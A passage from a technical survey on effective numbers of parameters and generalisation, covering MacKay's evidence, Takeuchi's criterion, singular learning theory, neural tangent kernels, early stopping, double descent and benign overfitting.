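MacKay preferred to rank models by their evidence, which is the probability a model assigns to the training data, averaged over its prior. The evidence combines the quality of the fit with a penalty of ½ log((h + z)/z) for each direction, so the penalty is larger for directions that the data determine more precisely. Across a hundred networks trained on one interpolation problem, the evidence correlated very well with test error. The correlation was much poorer when the prior gave all the weights the same decay rate, which is how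 most people apply weight decay today.

### Network width and double descent

These ideas received little attention in deep learning until Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, applied MacKay's sum to modern image networks under the name "effective dimensionality". In one of their smaller experiments, they trained a network with 2,181 parameters to separate two classes of points in the plane. Moving the weights by about 10, half the length of the whole weight vector, within the 500 flattest directions did not change the class of any point. But moving them by 0.1 within the three steepest directions visibly changed the boundary between the classes.

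Their main experiment trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, at many widths on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes). As the width grew, the test loss showed double descent. Once the networks were wide enough to bring the training loss close to zero, the effective dimensionality fell along with the test loss, although the number of parameters kept rising. Among networks with a training loss below 0.1, the correlation between effective dimensionality and test loss was 0.94. It was 0.93 when they varied both width and depth in a simpler convolutional network, and 0.88 for ResNet-18 with a fifth of the labels corrupted.

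The evidence doesn't establish that this explains double descent, although Maddox and colleagues present it as an explanation. They compared the count with the logarithm of the path-norm, a measure of the total size of the weights along all routes through the network, and the logarithm had the higher correlation in six of nine comparisons. They took the logarithm only after the raw path-norm had done badly, and they warn that it is sensitive to the sizes of the networks compared. Still, a measure with no connection to curvature tracked the same curve about as well. They also calculated only about the 100 largest eigenvalues, so the count couldn't exceed roughly 100 at any width.

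Their linear example is harder to accept. They fitted 200 points with 20 informative features and a growing number of pure-noise features, and reported that the effective dimensionality rose and then fell with the test error. If z and the scale of the features are fixed, adding features can't lower the effective dimensionality. Each new feature adds a matrix with no negative eigenvalues to the kernel matrix, so none of the values h can shrink, and neither can the sum. Something besides the extra features must have caused the fall. This argument may not apply to a neural network, because training changes its gradient features and a wider network may settle in a flatter region of the loss.

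### Takeuchi's criterion

The gap between training and test error depends on both the curvature of the loss and how much the gradient varies between examples. Takeuchi's 1976 criterion includes both. Let H now be the Hessian of the average loss per example, and let C be the average, over examples, of each example's gradient times its transpose. Both are evaluated at θ*, the weights that minimise the expected loss on new data.

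At θ* the average gradient over unlimited data is zero. Over n training examples it is a random vector with covariance C/n, and training responds by moving the weights by H⁻¹ times this vector. On average the move raises the expected loss on new data by Tr(H⁻¹C)/(2n), where Tr is the trace, and lowers the training loss by the same amount. The gap is therefore

test loss − training loss ≈ Tr(H⁻¹C)/n

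If the model is correct, meaning that some setting of its weights gives the true distribution of the labels, H and C are equal. The loss is −log f, where f is the probability that the model gives to the label, and its second derivative is the squared gradient of log f minus f″/f. When f is the true distribution, the average of f″/f is the second derivative of the total probability, which is zero because the total probability is always 1. With H and C equal, H⁻¹C is the identity matrix, its trace is the number of parameters, and the criterion reduces to Akaike's.

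The effective number of parameters changes when the model is wrong. Suppose someone estimates a mean while assuming noise of variance 1, but the true variance is 4. The loss is (y − m)²/2, so H = 1 and C = 4, and this one-parameter model has the same optimism as a correctly specified model with four parameters.

*On the interplay between noise and curvature* (2019) appears to be the first test of the criterion on neural networks. It covered five small architectures and three image data sets, with the images shrunk to 7 × 7 greyscale pixels so that the matrices could be computed exactly. Takeuchi's trace followed the generalisation gap closely, while the trace of the Hessian alone followed it much less closely.

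### Five thousand networks

Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, extended the test to more than 5,000 networks, with 12 architectures and four data sets. The criterion's derivation needs a single best setting of the weights and approximately Gaussian errors around it, and neural networks generally have neither. Naganuma and colleagues argue that both conditions hold, and so the criterion should work, in the kernel regime, where a very wide network's features barely change in training and the network behaves like a linear model. They used the ratio of parameters to training examples as a rough indicator of this regime.

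Computing the criterion exactly was impossible for the larger networks. Even for ResNet-8, a small image network, the Hessian would have needed about 200 terabytes of memory. They made several approximations:

- They replaced H with the Fisher information matrix, which is the average of the squared gradients when the labels come from the model's own predictions. This is close to H for a network that fits its labels well. They estimated it with one random label per input.
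- They kept only the blocks of each matrix that belong to single layers, or only the diagonal.
- For the cheapest version, they divided the trace of C by the trace of the Fisher matrix, which requires no inversion at all.

The diagonal version was 50 times faster than the exact calculation even on networks with at most 720 parameters, and it made the calculation possible for VGG-16, an image network with about 134 million. Within each combination of architecture and data set, they varied settings such as the learning rate and correlated the criterion with the gap between training and test loss. Some of the results for the ratio of traces follow. (TinyMNIST is a version of MNIST with shrunken images.)

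| Network | Data | Parameters per example | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-layer | TinyMNIST | 0.09 | −0.31 | −0.46 |
| 3-layer | TinyMNIST | 0.02 | −0.77 | −0.63 |
| 3-layer linear, with skip connections | TinyMNIST | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 6-layer | MNIST | 2.5 | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| Simple convolutional | MNIST | 269 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-8 | CIFAR-10 | 123 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
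| ResNet-8 | CIFAR-100 | 123 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 3,358 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

The correlations are high for the networks with many parameters per example, but they disappear or change sign for the nonlinear networks with few. Approximation error doesn't explain this for the three-layer network, because the exact calculation gave a rank correlation of −0.62. It partly explains the result for the two-layer network, where the exact calculation gave 0.53. The traces of the individual matrices didn't correlate with the gap in the larger experiments, so the combination of noise and curvature matters.

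Naganuma and colleagues read these results as support for their theory, but the comparison leaves the role of the kernel regime unclear. All the failures occurred in tiny networks with fewer parameters than examples. None of the settings was a large network known to have changed its features substantially, a case that the theory rules out but that is usual in practice. Naganuma and colleagues didn't measure how much the features changed during training, and they acknowledge that a high ratio of parameters to examples doesn't guarantee the kernel regime. They also left out two standard techniques, batch normalisation and data augmentation, to stay closer to that regime.

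The ratio of traces is also no longer a count of parameters. If C were twice the Fisher matrix, Takeuchi's trace would be twice the number of parameters, but the ratio would be 2 for a network of any size. The ratio is therefore unsuitable for comparing a small network with a large one, though this doesn't affect the correlations, because the architecture was fixed for each.

Both this study and the 2019 one computed the criterion on held-out examples. Anyone with labels for such examples can measure the gap directly, so the correlations show that the formula describes the gap, but not that training data alone can predict it. Naganuma and colleagues found one practical use, which they tried on only one problem. When they tuned ResNet-8 on CIFAR-10 by stopping unpromising runs early, using the criterion kept the run that would turn out best, while using validation loss left them with the third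 best. They also cite a comparison of more than 40 measures by Nakai and colleagues (2026), in which information criteria often had negligible predictive power on ordinary test data but could do well when the test data came from a different distribution.

### Rescaled weights

Dinh and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that one can change the curvature of a network's loss without changing the function the network computes. For example, suppose a network with two weights outputs a·b·x, and the best value of ab is 1. With the loss (ab − 1)²/2, the Hessian at any point where ab = 1 has eigenvalues a² + b² and 0. The larger eigenvalue is 2 at a = b = 1 and about 100 at a = 10, b = 0.1. With z = 1, MacKay's sum is 0.67 at the first point and 0.99 at the second, though the predictions are identical. In any network with ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged),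 multiplying the weights into a unit by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 also changes the curvature but not the predictions.

Maddox and colleagues accept this and compare only networks with the same parameterisation. A better defence comes from the prior. Weight decay penalises a² + b², so the penalty is 50 times as large at the second point as at the first, and training with enough decay would drive the weights back to the balanced solution. MacKay's count measures curvature relative to that penalty. The defence is weak for networks trained with little or no decay.

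Takeuchi's trace avoids the problem if H is invertible. A change of coordinates transforms H and C in the same way, and the effects cancel in the trace of H⁻¹C. Two of the practical shortcuts lose this property in general: adding a constant to the eigenvalues of H before inverting it, and using the ratio of traces.

### Flat valleys and the learning coefficient

A deeper difficulty is that H may have no inverse. In the two-weight network, every point on the curve ab = 1 minimises the loss, so the minimum is a valley instead of a single point, and H has a zero eigenvalue there. Statisticians call such models singular. Neural networks are singular for many reasons; for instance, if a hidden unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any values without changing the output.

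*On the interplay between noise and curvature* discards the smallest eigenvalues before inverting, and flat directions add nothing to MacKay's sum. Both methods work along the curve ab = 1, where one direction is curved and one is flat. Both fail when the best value of ab is 0. The best points then form two lines, a = 0 and b = 0, and every second derivative is zero where they cross. The Hessian gives a count of zero there, but the data do constrain the weights, since a and b can't both be large.

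Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory replaces curvature with volume. Take all the weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum, and see how fast their volume shrinks as ε does. For an ordinary model with d parameters these settings form an ellipsoid with volume proportional to ε^(d/2). In general the volume behaves like

ε^q × (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where q is the learning coefficient and m, a whole number, is its multiplicity. (The literature writes λ for q.) Since q is d/2 for an ordinary model, 2q serves as an effective number of parameters.

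In the crossing-lines example with loss (ab)², the fraction of the square between −1 and 1 where the loss is below ε is √ε(1 + ½ log(1/ε)). So q = 1/2 and m = 2, and the network has one effective parameter, not two or zero. For ε = 0.0001 the fraction is 5.6%, compared with 0.008% for the ordinary two-parameter loss a² + b².

The learning coefficient also corrects MacKay's evidence for singular models. In an ordinary model each h grows in proportion to n, so the penalties of ½ log((h + z)/z) per direction add up to about (d/2) log n for large n. Watanabe proved that in a singular model the total is q log n, apart from a smaller term that involves m. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that q is less than d/2 whenever the best settings form a curve or surface.

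Watanabe's definition covers the whole set of best weights, but training ends at one point. Lau and colleagues therefore defined a local learning coefficient, which uses only the volume near the trained weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that a small value means more of the nearby settings reach a similarly low loss, which indicates a simpler solution. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports a proof by Lau and colleagues that smooth, invertible changes of coordinates leave the local coefficient unchanged, which answers the rescaling objection.

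The learning coefficient is difficult to calculate. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) lists exact results for deep linear networks and some ReLU networks, and derives upper bounds for three-layer networks with smoother activations. For larger networks, researchers estimate the coefficient by sampling weights in a random walk near the trained solution and recording how much the loss rises. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes that this sampling is not guaranteed to have converged, and that tuning it takes a lot of work when the true value is unknown.

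Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) checked these estimates indirectly in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. They proved that, for a singular model, the extra length needed to transmit both the fitted model and its data can be as small as about q log n, so a model with a lower coefficient should be easier to compress. They then compressed several Pythia language models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, at many points in training. Models with higher estimated coefficients tended to allow less compression before their loss rose by a set amount. When they compressed the models by storing each weight with fewer bits, the relationship was close to linear over much of training.

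This suggests that the estimates measure something real in large networks. The evidence about generalisation is weaker, because Urdshals and colleagues compared the coefficient with compressibility, not with the gap between training and test loss. In addition, Watanabe's theorems describe Bayesian prediction, which averages over all plausible weights, while practitioners usually train one network by gradient descent. *Math for AI safety* calls it a central open question whether the same geometry predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

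## Effective dimension of kernels and wide networks, from 2003

The ridge formula also works for models with infinitely many parameters, which is what many kernel methods use. A kernel function k(x, x′) gives the inner product φ(x)·φ(x′) for any two inputs, not only the training ones. For inputs between −1 and 1, one example is

k(x, x′) = exp(xx′) = 1 + xx′ + (xx′)²/2 + (xx′)³/6 + …

Its feature vector is (1, x, x²/√2, x³/√6, …), with one entry for every power of x. The coefficients shrink quickly, to about 0.0005 for the tenth power. A feature with such a small coefficient needs a very large weight to have a visible effect, so a ridge penalty discourages its use, much as the growing penalty did in Wilson's polynomial.

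Nobody has to store these vectors. At a new input x, ridge regression predicts

k(x)ᵀ(K + nλI)⁻¹y

where K is the kernel matrix of the training inputs and k(x) lists the n kernel values between x and each of them.

*Effective Dimension and Generalization of Kernel Learning* (Zhang, 2003) defined the effective dimension of a kernel as the sum of s/(s + λ) over the eigenvalues s of the population covariance. This sum can exceed n, unlike the degrees of freedom of ridge regression, which use the empirical covariance. It is finite for any λ above zero if the total variance is finite, because each term is at most s/λ.

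Zhang's error bounds hold only if λ is large enough for the sample size n. In the worst case, a λ of order 1/√n is large enough, and the effective dimension is then at most of order √n. A kernel method has n parameters, one per training example, so most of them are redundant at this λ. For the exponential kernel above, the effective dimension grows even more slowly, like log n / log log n. Hastie and Zhu noted in 2006 that the kernel matrix of the training data can itself have an effective dimension below n.

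Zhang's later paper, *Learning Bounds for Kernel Regression Using Effective Data Dimensionality*, attributes the success of kernels to an effective dimension that is usually small. It criticises the use of that success as proof that kernels escape the "curse of dimensionality" (the rapid growth in the data needed as the number of dimensions rises). The effective dimension depends on λ, however, and for a kernel with infinitely many nonzero eigenvalues it grows without limit as λ falls to zero. These bounds therefore guarantee nothing for a kernel method that fits noisy labels exactly.

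### Power-law spectra and learning rates

Caponnetto and De Vito, in *Optimal Rates for Regularized Least-Squares Algorithm* (2007), used the effective dimension to find how fast the error of kernel ridge regression falls as n grows. They bounded the excess error, meaning the error beyond that of the best function the kernel can represent. Apart from constants and smaller terms, the bound is the sum of a bias term that grows with λ and a variance term, which is the noise variance σ² times the effective dimension divided by n. The variance term matches the σ²p/n of least squares, with the effective dimension in place of p.

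Suppose the ith eigenvalue is i^(−α), with a decay exponent α above 1. About λ^(−1/α) eigenvalues exceed λ, and each of them adds between a half and one to the effective dimension. The later terms are roughly i^(−α)/λ each, and they add up to another multiple of λ^(−1/α). Replacing the sum with an integral gives

effective dimension ≈ λ^(−1/α) × (π/α)/sin(π/α)

which is too high by about a half in the cases below. The exact sums are:

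| λ | α = 2 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15.2 | 3.0 |
| 0.0001 | 156.6 | 10.6 |

The constant comes from Sutherland (2017), *Fixing an error in Caponnetto and de Vito (2007)*, which corrects an original constant that could be too small. For eigenvalues 0.1/i² and λ = 0.001, the true sum is 15.2, but the original formula gives an upper bound of 6.3. Sutherland's version gives 15.7. The mistake doesn't affect the learning rates, which depend only on the power of λ.

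The bias depends on the target function as well as the kernel. Caponnetto and De Vito describe the target with a number c between 1 and 2, which is larger when more of the target lies along the leading eigenvectors. The bias is then at most proportional to λ^c. A larger λ raises the bias and lowers the effective dimension, and the two parts of the bound balance when λ^c equals λ^(−1/α)/n. Solving for λ gives

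λ = n^(−α/(αc + 1)), with excess error proportional to n^(−αc/(αc + 1))

There is an extra logarithmic factor when c = 1. With α = 2, c = 2 and 100,000 examples, λ is 0.01, so ridge regression fits about 15 effective parameters. The excess error falls as n^(−4/5). With α = 4 it would fall as n^(−8/9), and with a finite number of features as 1/n. Caponnetto and De Vito also prove that no method can achieve a faster rate over all problems with the same α and c.

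Zhang had already worked out the important special case of smoothing splines in one dimension. If the penalty applies to the mth derivative of the fitted function, the eigenvalues fall as i^(−2m) and the error falls as n^(−2m/(2m + 1)), which was known to be the best possible rate.

The best λ is hard to choose in practice because it depends on α and c, which are rarely known in advance. The theorem also requires n to be at least some multiple of the effective dimension divided by λ, so that the empirical covariance is close to the population covariance on the scale of λ. When n is smaller than this, the sample acts like extra regularisation, and a later section gives the resulting effective ridge.

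### The tangent kernel

A neural network isn't linear in its weights, but it is approximately linear if training moves them only slightly. Write θ for the weights and θ₀ for their initial values. To first order,

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + (θ − θ₀)·∇f(x; θ₀)

where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. The right-hand side is a linear model in θ − θ₀, and its feature vector is the gradient at the initial weights. The corresponding kernel is the tangent kernel:

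k(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀)

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that as a network's hidden layers become infinitely wide, its neural tangent kernel at random initialisation converges to a fixed function that depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the initial weights. They also proved that, in the same limit, the kernel stays constant during training. A very wide network trained by gradient descent therefore behaves like a kernel method, even though its weights change.

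A small example shows why width has this effect. Extend the two-weight network of the previous section to m hidden units, with output

f(x) = (a₁b₁ + … + a_m b_m)x/√m

The linear network f(x) = m^(-1/2) Σ a_j b_j x, with m hidden units, has tangent kernel xx′ times the average of a_j² + b_j² over the units. Suppose this average starts at 2 and the output at 0, and gradient descent with tiny steps raises the output at x = 1 to F. Training keeps the square of the sum of a_j² + b_j², minus the square of the sum of 2a_j b_j, constant, so the average ends at 2√(1 + F²/m). For F = 1, it rises to 2.83 with one hidden unit but only to 2.01 with a hundred, because a wide network spreads the change in output over many weights and each moves only a little.

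A network of finite width can also be in this kernel regime. Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, show that its solution is close to that of the linear model if the gradient features change slowly enough over the distance the weights must move to fit the labels.

### Which directions a network learns first

In the kernel regime one can follow training exactly. Take gradient descent with tiny steps on half the mean squared error, and let t be the number of steps times the learning rate. If r is the vector of errors on the n training examples, then

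dr/dt = −(K/n)r

The error along an eigenvector of K/n with eigenvalue s shrinks in proportion to exp(−st), so the model learns faster along directions with larger eigenvalues. Researchers call this pattern spectral bias, because directions with large eigenvalues typically correspond to smooth functions and those with small eigenvalues to rapidly varying ones.

Jacot and colleagues found that the three largest eigenvalues for 512 MNIST digits and a network of width 10,000 were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. So the error along the first direction halves every 15 units of time, and along the second every 640. The first direction is almost the constant function because they didn't centre the kernel, so the network first learns little more than the average label.

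They then trained networks of widths 100, 1,000 and 10,000 on a target that differed from the initial output only along the second direction. The wider the network, the more closely its output followed the straight path and exponential decay that the theory predicts. Narrower networks converged faster, which surprised them. They suggested that the kernel grows during training in narrow networks, which has the same effect as raising the learning rate. In a separate experiment, the kernel grew noticeably in 200 steps at width 500 but hardly at all at width 10,000.

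Bowman and Montúfar, in *Spectral Bias Outside the Training Set for Deep Networks*, extended these results from errors on the training examples to errors on new inputs. They proved that, early in training, a wide network learns each eigenfunction of the kernel (the counterpart of an eigenvector over all possible inputs) at a rate set by its eigenvalue. The proof covers fully connected, convolutional and residual networks with smooth activations. It requires the width to grow only in proportion to the number of examples, whereas most earlier proofs needed wider networks.

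The theorem applies only early in training. Its bound on the squared difference between the real network and the idealised one grows as t², so for a given width and sample size it eventually becomes too loose to be informative. The theorem also assumes noiseless labels. It therefore supports the claim about the order in which networks learn, but it doesn't explain why a network trained until it fits noisy labels exactly should predict well.

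### Degrees of freedom over training time

After time t, gradient descent has fitted a share 1 − exp(−st) of the labels' component along an eigenvector with eigenvalue s. Training for a fixed time with a fixed kernel is thus a linear smoother, and the trace of its hat matrix is

df(t) = sum of 1 − exp(−st) over the eigenvalues s of K/n

A random initial output doesn't change this, because it doesn't depend on the labels. For the five-eigenvalue spectrum used throughout, the shares are:

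| Eigenvalue | t = 0.1 | t = 1 | t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.798 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 0.330 | 0.982 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.095 | 0.632 | 1.000 |
| 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.221 | 0.918 |
| 0.0625 | 0.006 | 0.061 | 0.465 |
| **Degrees of freedom** | **1.25** | **2.90** | **4.38** |
| Ridge regression with λ = 1/t | 1.02 | 2.50 | 3.98 |

As training continues, the fit responds to the labels in more directions, though the number of parameters stays at five. If the spectrum has decay exponent α, the degrees of freedom grow roughly as t^(1/α), where t is training time, so with α = 2 getting ten times as many takes a hundred times as much training. With finite data, the growth stops at the number of nonzero eigenvalues, when the model fits every label it can.

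Stopping early therefore acts as regularisation, an idea much older than the tangent kernel. Applied mathematicians were using it by 1974, and it appeared in neural network training by 1989, according to *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018).

The last row of the table uses λ = 1/t, as Ali and colleagues do. Early stopping then shrinks each direction less than ridge regression does, because exp(−st) is never larger than 1/(1 + st). But the ratio of 1 − exp(−st) to s/(s + 1/t) never exceeds about 1.30, so the degrees of freedom at time t are between 1 and 1.30 times those of the matching ridge fit.

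The same ratio also bounds the error. Ali and colleagues prove that, for every t and any features, the expected squared error in the weights under early stopping is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression with λ = 1/t (1.69 is about the square of 1.30). The same bound applies to predictions at the training inputs, and to those at new inputs when averaged over true weight vectors pointing in all directions equally. With the best t and the best λ, the average error of early stopping is between 1 and 1.22 times that of ridge regression.

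Early stopping is in fact exactly a ridge-type method, but with a different penalty for each direction. A direction with eigenvalue s has the penalty

s/(exp(st) − 1)

in place of λ. At t = 1 this is 0.97 for the smallest eigenvalue in the table, 0.58 for the middle one and about 0.000002 for the largest. Directions that gradient descent has barely begun to fit carry a penalty close to 1/t, as in ordinary ridge regression, while those it has finished fitting carry almost none.

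### A constant that doesn't depend on the data

One recent result seems to conflict with an effective dimension that keeps growing. Shukla (2025), in *The Spectral Dimension of NTKs is Constant*, studied the participation ratio, which is the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. If r eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is r. Shukla proved that the participation ratio of an n × n tangent kernel matrix at initialisation tends to a constant as n grows:

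(E[k(x, x)])² / E[k(x, x′)²]

where x and x′ are independent inputs. The proof is short. The eigenvalues of K add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, which is about n times the average of k(x, x). Their squares add up to the sum of all the squared entries of K, which for large n is about n² times the average of k(x, x′)². The factors of n² cancel.

The argument works for any kernel with well-behaved averages, not just those from neural networks. The limit is also the participation ratio of the population spectrum. For a power-law spectrum, it is finite only if α exceeds 1.

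Shukla measured the ratio on CIFAR-10 for ResNets with 20 and 56 layers, at two widths and with 1,000 to 50,000 images. The ratio stayed between about 1.0 and 1.3. For one of the 20-layer networks, the formula predicted 1.12 and the fitted limit was 1.13.

This is compatible with a growing effective dimension because the largest eigenvalues dominate the participation ratio. When the eigenvalues are i^(−2), the ratio is exactly 2.5, while the effective dimension is 15.2 at λ = 0.01 and 156.6 at λ = 0.0001. The five-eigenvalue spectrum gives 1.66. Setting its two smallest eigenvalues to zero lowers the participation ratio only to 1.62, but lowers the effective dimension at λ = 0.1 from 3.98 to 2.88. The participation ratio contains no λ and no t, so it can't register whether a model has started to fit the small directions. (A toy example in Shukla's paper, with eigenvalues 10, 1, 1, 1, 1 and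 1, gives a ratio of 1.05. The correct figure is 15²/105, or 2.14.)

Shukla's description of the low constant as a form of implicit regularisation seems too strong, because the networks were untrained and the paper doesn't compare the ratio with test error. We may also learn little about the data from a value near 1, since the kernel was not centred. The participation ratio of just the three MNIST eigenvalues that Jacot and colleagues reported is 1.08, and almost all of the largest eigenvalue comes from the constant function. A network could have such a ratio and still use hundreds of directions with small eigenvalues to fit its labels.

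Bowman and Montúfar plotted the first 1,000 tangent kernel eigenvalues for a convolutional network on MNIST and a shallow network on CIFAR-10. Both spectra had a few very large eigenvalues followed by a long tail of small ones. They also cite a proof by Velikanov and Yarotsky that the tail follows a power law for ReLU networks. The effective dimension of such a kernel should therefore grow as a power of 1/λ.

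### When the kernel changes

These results depend on the kernel staying fixed, which it usually doesn't in real networks. It changes even in ordinary classification with cross-entropy, the usual loss. This loss is lowest when the network gives the correct class a probability of exactly 1, which requires the outputs to be infinite before they are converted to probabilities. Without regularisation, the weights therefore keep moving away from their initial values, and the linear approximation fails at any width.

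Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, found two ways to restore the linear approximation. One is to penalise the distance of the weights from their initial values (ordinary weight decay pulls them towards zero instead). The other is to use labels that give every class a positive probability, as label smoothing does. They prove that with either method, the gap between the network and its linear approximation shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the width.

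A fixed kernel can also be a poor model of a network that learns well. Misiakiewicz and Montanari give the example of targets that depend on only one direction in the input space. A kernel chosen without using the labels would favour that direction only by chance, whereas training can turn a network's hidden units towards it, which is called feature learning. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, describe a shift in the theory from the "lazy" regime, where features stay nearly fixed, towards models of how features evolve. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, makes the narrower point that a theorem about the lazy regime may explain why wide networks converge without explaining feature learning.

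Feature learning also makes the trace of the hat matrix an unreliable measure of degrees of freedom, as in Hastie's boosting example. Once the kernel has changed in response to the labels, the hat matrix depends on them too. Using the kernel from the end of training instead of the beginning wouldn't solve the problem, because that kernel already depends on the labels.

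## Models that fit the noise and still predict well, from 2019

The error bounds of Zhang and of Caponnetto and De Vito apply only when the ridge parameter is above zero, so they don't cover a model that fits every noisy label exactly. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018, final version 2019), Belkin, Hsu and colleagues measured how well such models predict as they get larger.

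### Double descent

Their main experiment used 10,000 MNIST digits. They computed N random features of each image, where each feature was a wave with a random direction and frequency, and fitted the weights by minimum-norm least squares.

For N well below 10,000, the test error followed the textbook U shape, falling and then rising. It peaked at N = 10,000, where the model first has enough features to fit every label (the interpolation threshold). The classifier had no predictive ability at that point. Beyond the threshold, the error fell again, to below the bottom of the U. The kernel machine corresponding to infinitely many features did better than the model with any finite N.

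A network with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 digits, gave a similar curve with its peak near 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units. The threshold is ten times the number of examples because the network has ten outputs to fit for each one. Random forests gave the same shape, but Belkin and colleagues measured their size by the number of leaves per tree until the trees fit the training data exactly, and by the number of trees after that. A later section discusses this change of measure.

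The curve wasn't new. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) credits Belkin and colleagues with the name "double descent" but finds the pattern in studies of linear models from 1995, and *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) cites related work from 1989. Belkin and colleagues suggest that people overlooked the curve because they nearly always regularised large models, which flattens the peak.

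They attribute the second descent to shorter weight vectors, which more features make possible. When they fitted ten points on a line with random ReLU features, the length of the weight vector (rescaled for the number of features) was about 695 with 40 features and 159 with 4,000, and the curve with 4,000 features was visibly smoother.

Test error peaks when there are as many features as examples, because some eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix are then close to zero, which makes the fitted weights along those directions very large and noisy. With ten times as many features as examples, every nonzero eigenvalue is well above zero and this problem disappears.

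### Every interpolating model has n degrees of freedom

Degrees of freedom can't account for the second descent. If a model fits every label, then ŷ_i = y_i, and Efron's definition gives

df = (1/σ²) × the sum over i of Cov(y_i, y_i) = nσ²/σ² = n

The table uses 100 examples, independent Gaussian features of variance 1, and labels that are pure noise of variance 1. The last column is the expected excess error on new inputs, which is p/(n − p − 1) below the threshold and n/(p − n − 1) above it.

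| Features | Degrees of freedom | Excess error from noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 50 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 90 | 10.0 |
| 110 | 100 | 11.1 |
| 200 | 100 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.11 |

The models with 110 and 1,000 features have the same count, but one has 100 times the other's excess error. *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (2021) plots the same mismatch for 20 examples and up to 100 variables.

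Patil and colleagues point out that the degrees-of-freedom count is correct as a measure of optimism. Every interpolating model has zero training error and an expected error of 2σ² on new labels at the training inputs, as Efron's theorem implies. The models differ only between the training inputs, where some are smooth and others fluctuate sharply.

### When fitting noise does little harm

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out which spectra make interpolation safe. They studied the minimum-norm solution and described the population eigenvalues s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … with two tail effective ranks:

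r_k = (s_{k+1} + s_{k+2} + …) / s_{k+1}

R_k = (s_{k+1} + s_{k+2} + …)² / (s_{k+1}² + s_{k+2}² + …)

The effective ranks r_k and R_k both exclude the k largest eigenvalues and measure how many eigenvalues of comparable size remain. If m equal eigenvalues remain, both ranks are m. Otherwise r_k is smaller than R_k, which is the participation ratio of the remaining eigenvalues.

Let k be the first index at which r_k is at least a certain constant times n. The theorem states that the excess error due to noise is, up to constant factors,

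σ² × (k/n + n/R_k)

If no k below some fixed fraction of n qualifies, the excess error is at least a constant times σ². Noise therefore adds little error only if k is much smaller than n and R_k is much larger than n, which requires far more than n directions of small variance.

The kernel matrix K is the sum of a part from the k leading directions (the head) and a part from the rest (the tail). Each diagonal entry of the tail part is the squared length of one input's tail features, which is about T, the sum of the tail eigenvalues. Each off-diagonal entry is the inner product of the tail features of two unrelated inputs, and has variance T²/R_k. When the tail has many directions with comparable eigenvalues, the off-diagonal entries are small compared with T, so the tail part is close to T times the identity matrix.

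Kernel ridge regression adds nλ to the diagonal of K, so the tail acts like a ridge parameter of T/n, even without an explicit ridge penalty. The head directions then behave as in an ordinary regression with k features, which gives the k/n term.

The tail features fit the residual left by the head, which is mostly noise. The inner product of a training input's tail features with themselves is T, which is large enough to reproduce that input's residual. A new input's tail features have small inner products, with random signs, with those of all n training inputs. Their combined effect has variance nσ²/R_k, the second term. The fitted function is therefore a sensible regression with a narrow spike at each training input, and new inputs almost never land on a spike.

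Take ten eigenvalues of 1 and a thousand of 0.001, with n = 100. The tail sum T is 1, and at k = 10

r₁₀ = 1/0.001 = 1,000 and R₁₀ = 1²/(1,000 × 0.001²) = 1,000

The two terms of the bound, 10/100 and 100/1,000, sum to 0.2. The tail supplies a ridge parameter of 0.01, which shrinks the ten large directions by only 1%. Least squares on those ten features alone would have an excess error of 0.11σ², so fitting all the noise roughly doubles the excess error, but it remains small. The theorem doesn't specify its constants, but the exact error for this spectrum, given in the next section, is close to 0.2σ².

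A fast-decaying spectrum behaves differently. Suppose the running example (16, 4, 1, 0.25, 0.0625) continued forever, with each eigenvalue a quarter of the one before. Then r_k is 4/3 and R_k is 5/3 at every k, so the tail never contains even two comparable directions. The model has infinitely many features, but only about n of them have enough variance to help fit n labels, so it is in effect always at the interpolation threshold.

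### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

In *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022), Mallinar, Simon and colleagues sorted methods by what happens to their test error as n grows. Overfitting is benign if the error approaches σ², the lowest possible value. It is tempered if the error settles at a higher constant, and catastrophic if it grows without limit (or, in classification, reaches the level of random guessing).

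For kernel regression without a ridge penalty, the spectrum determines the type of overfitting. In *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression*, Zhou, Vardi and colleagues (2023) later reduced the rule to the limit of k/r_k as k grows, for a fixed spectrum with infinitely many nonzero eigenvalues.

| ith eigenvalue | Limit of k/r_k | Limit of test error | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
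| 1/(i log² i) | 0 | σ² | Benign |
| i^(−α), α > 1 | α − 1 | ασ² | Tempered |
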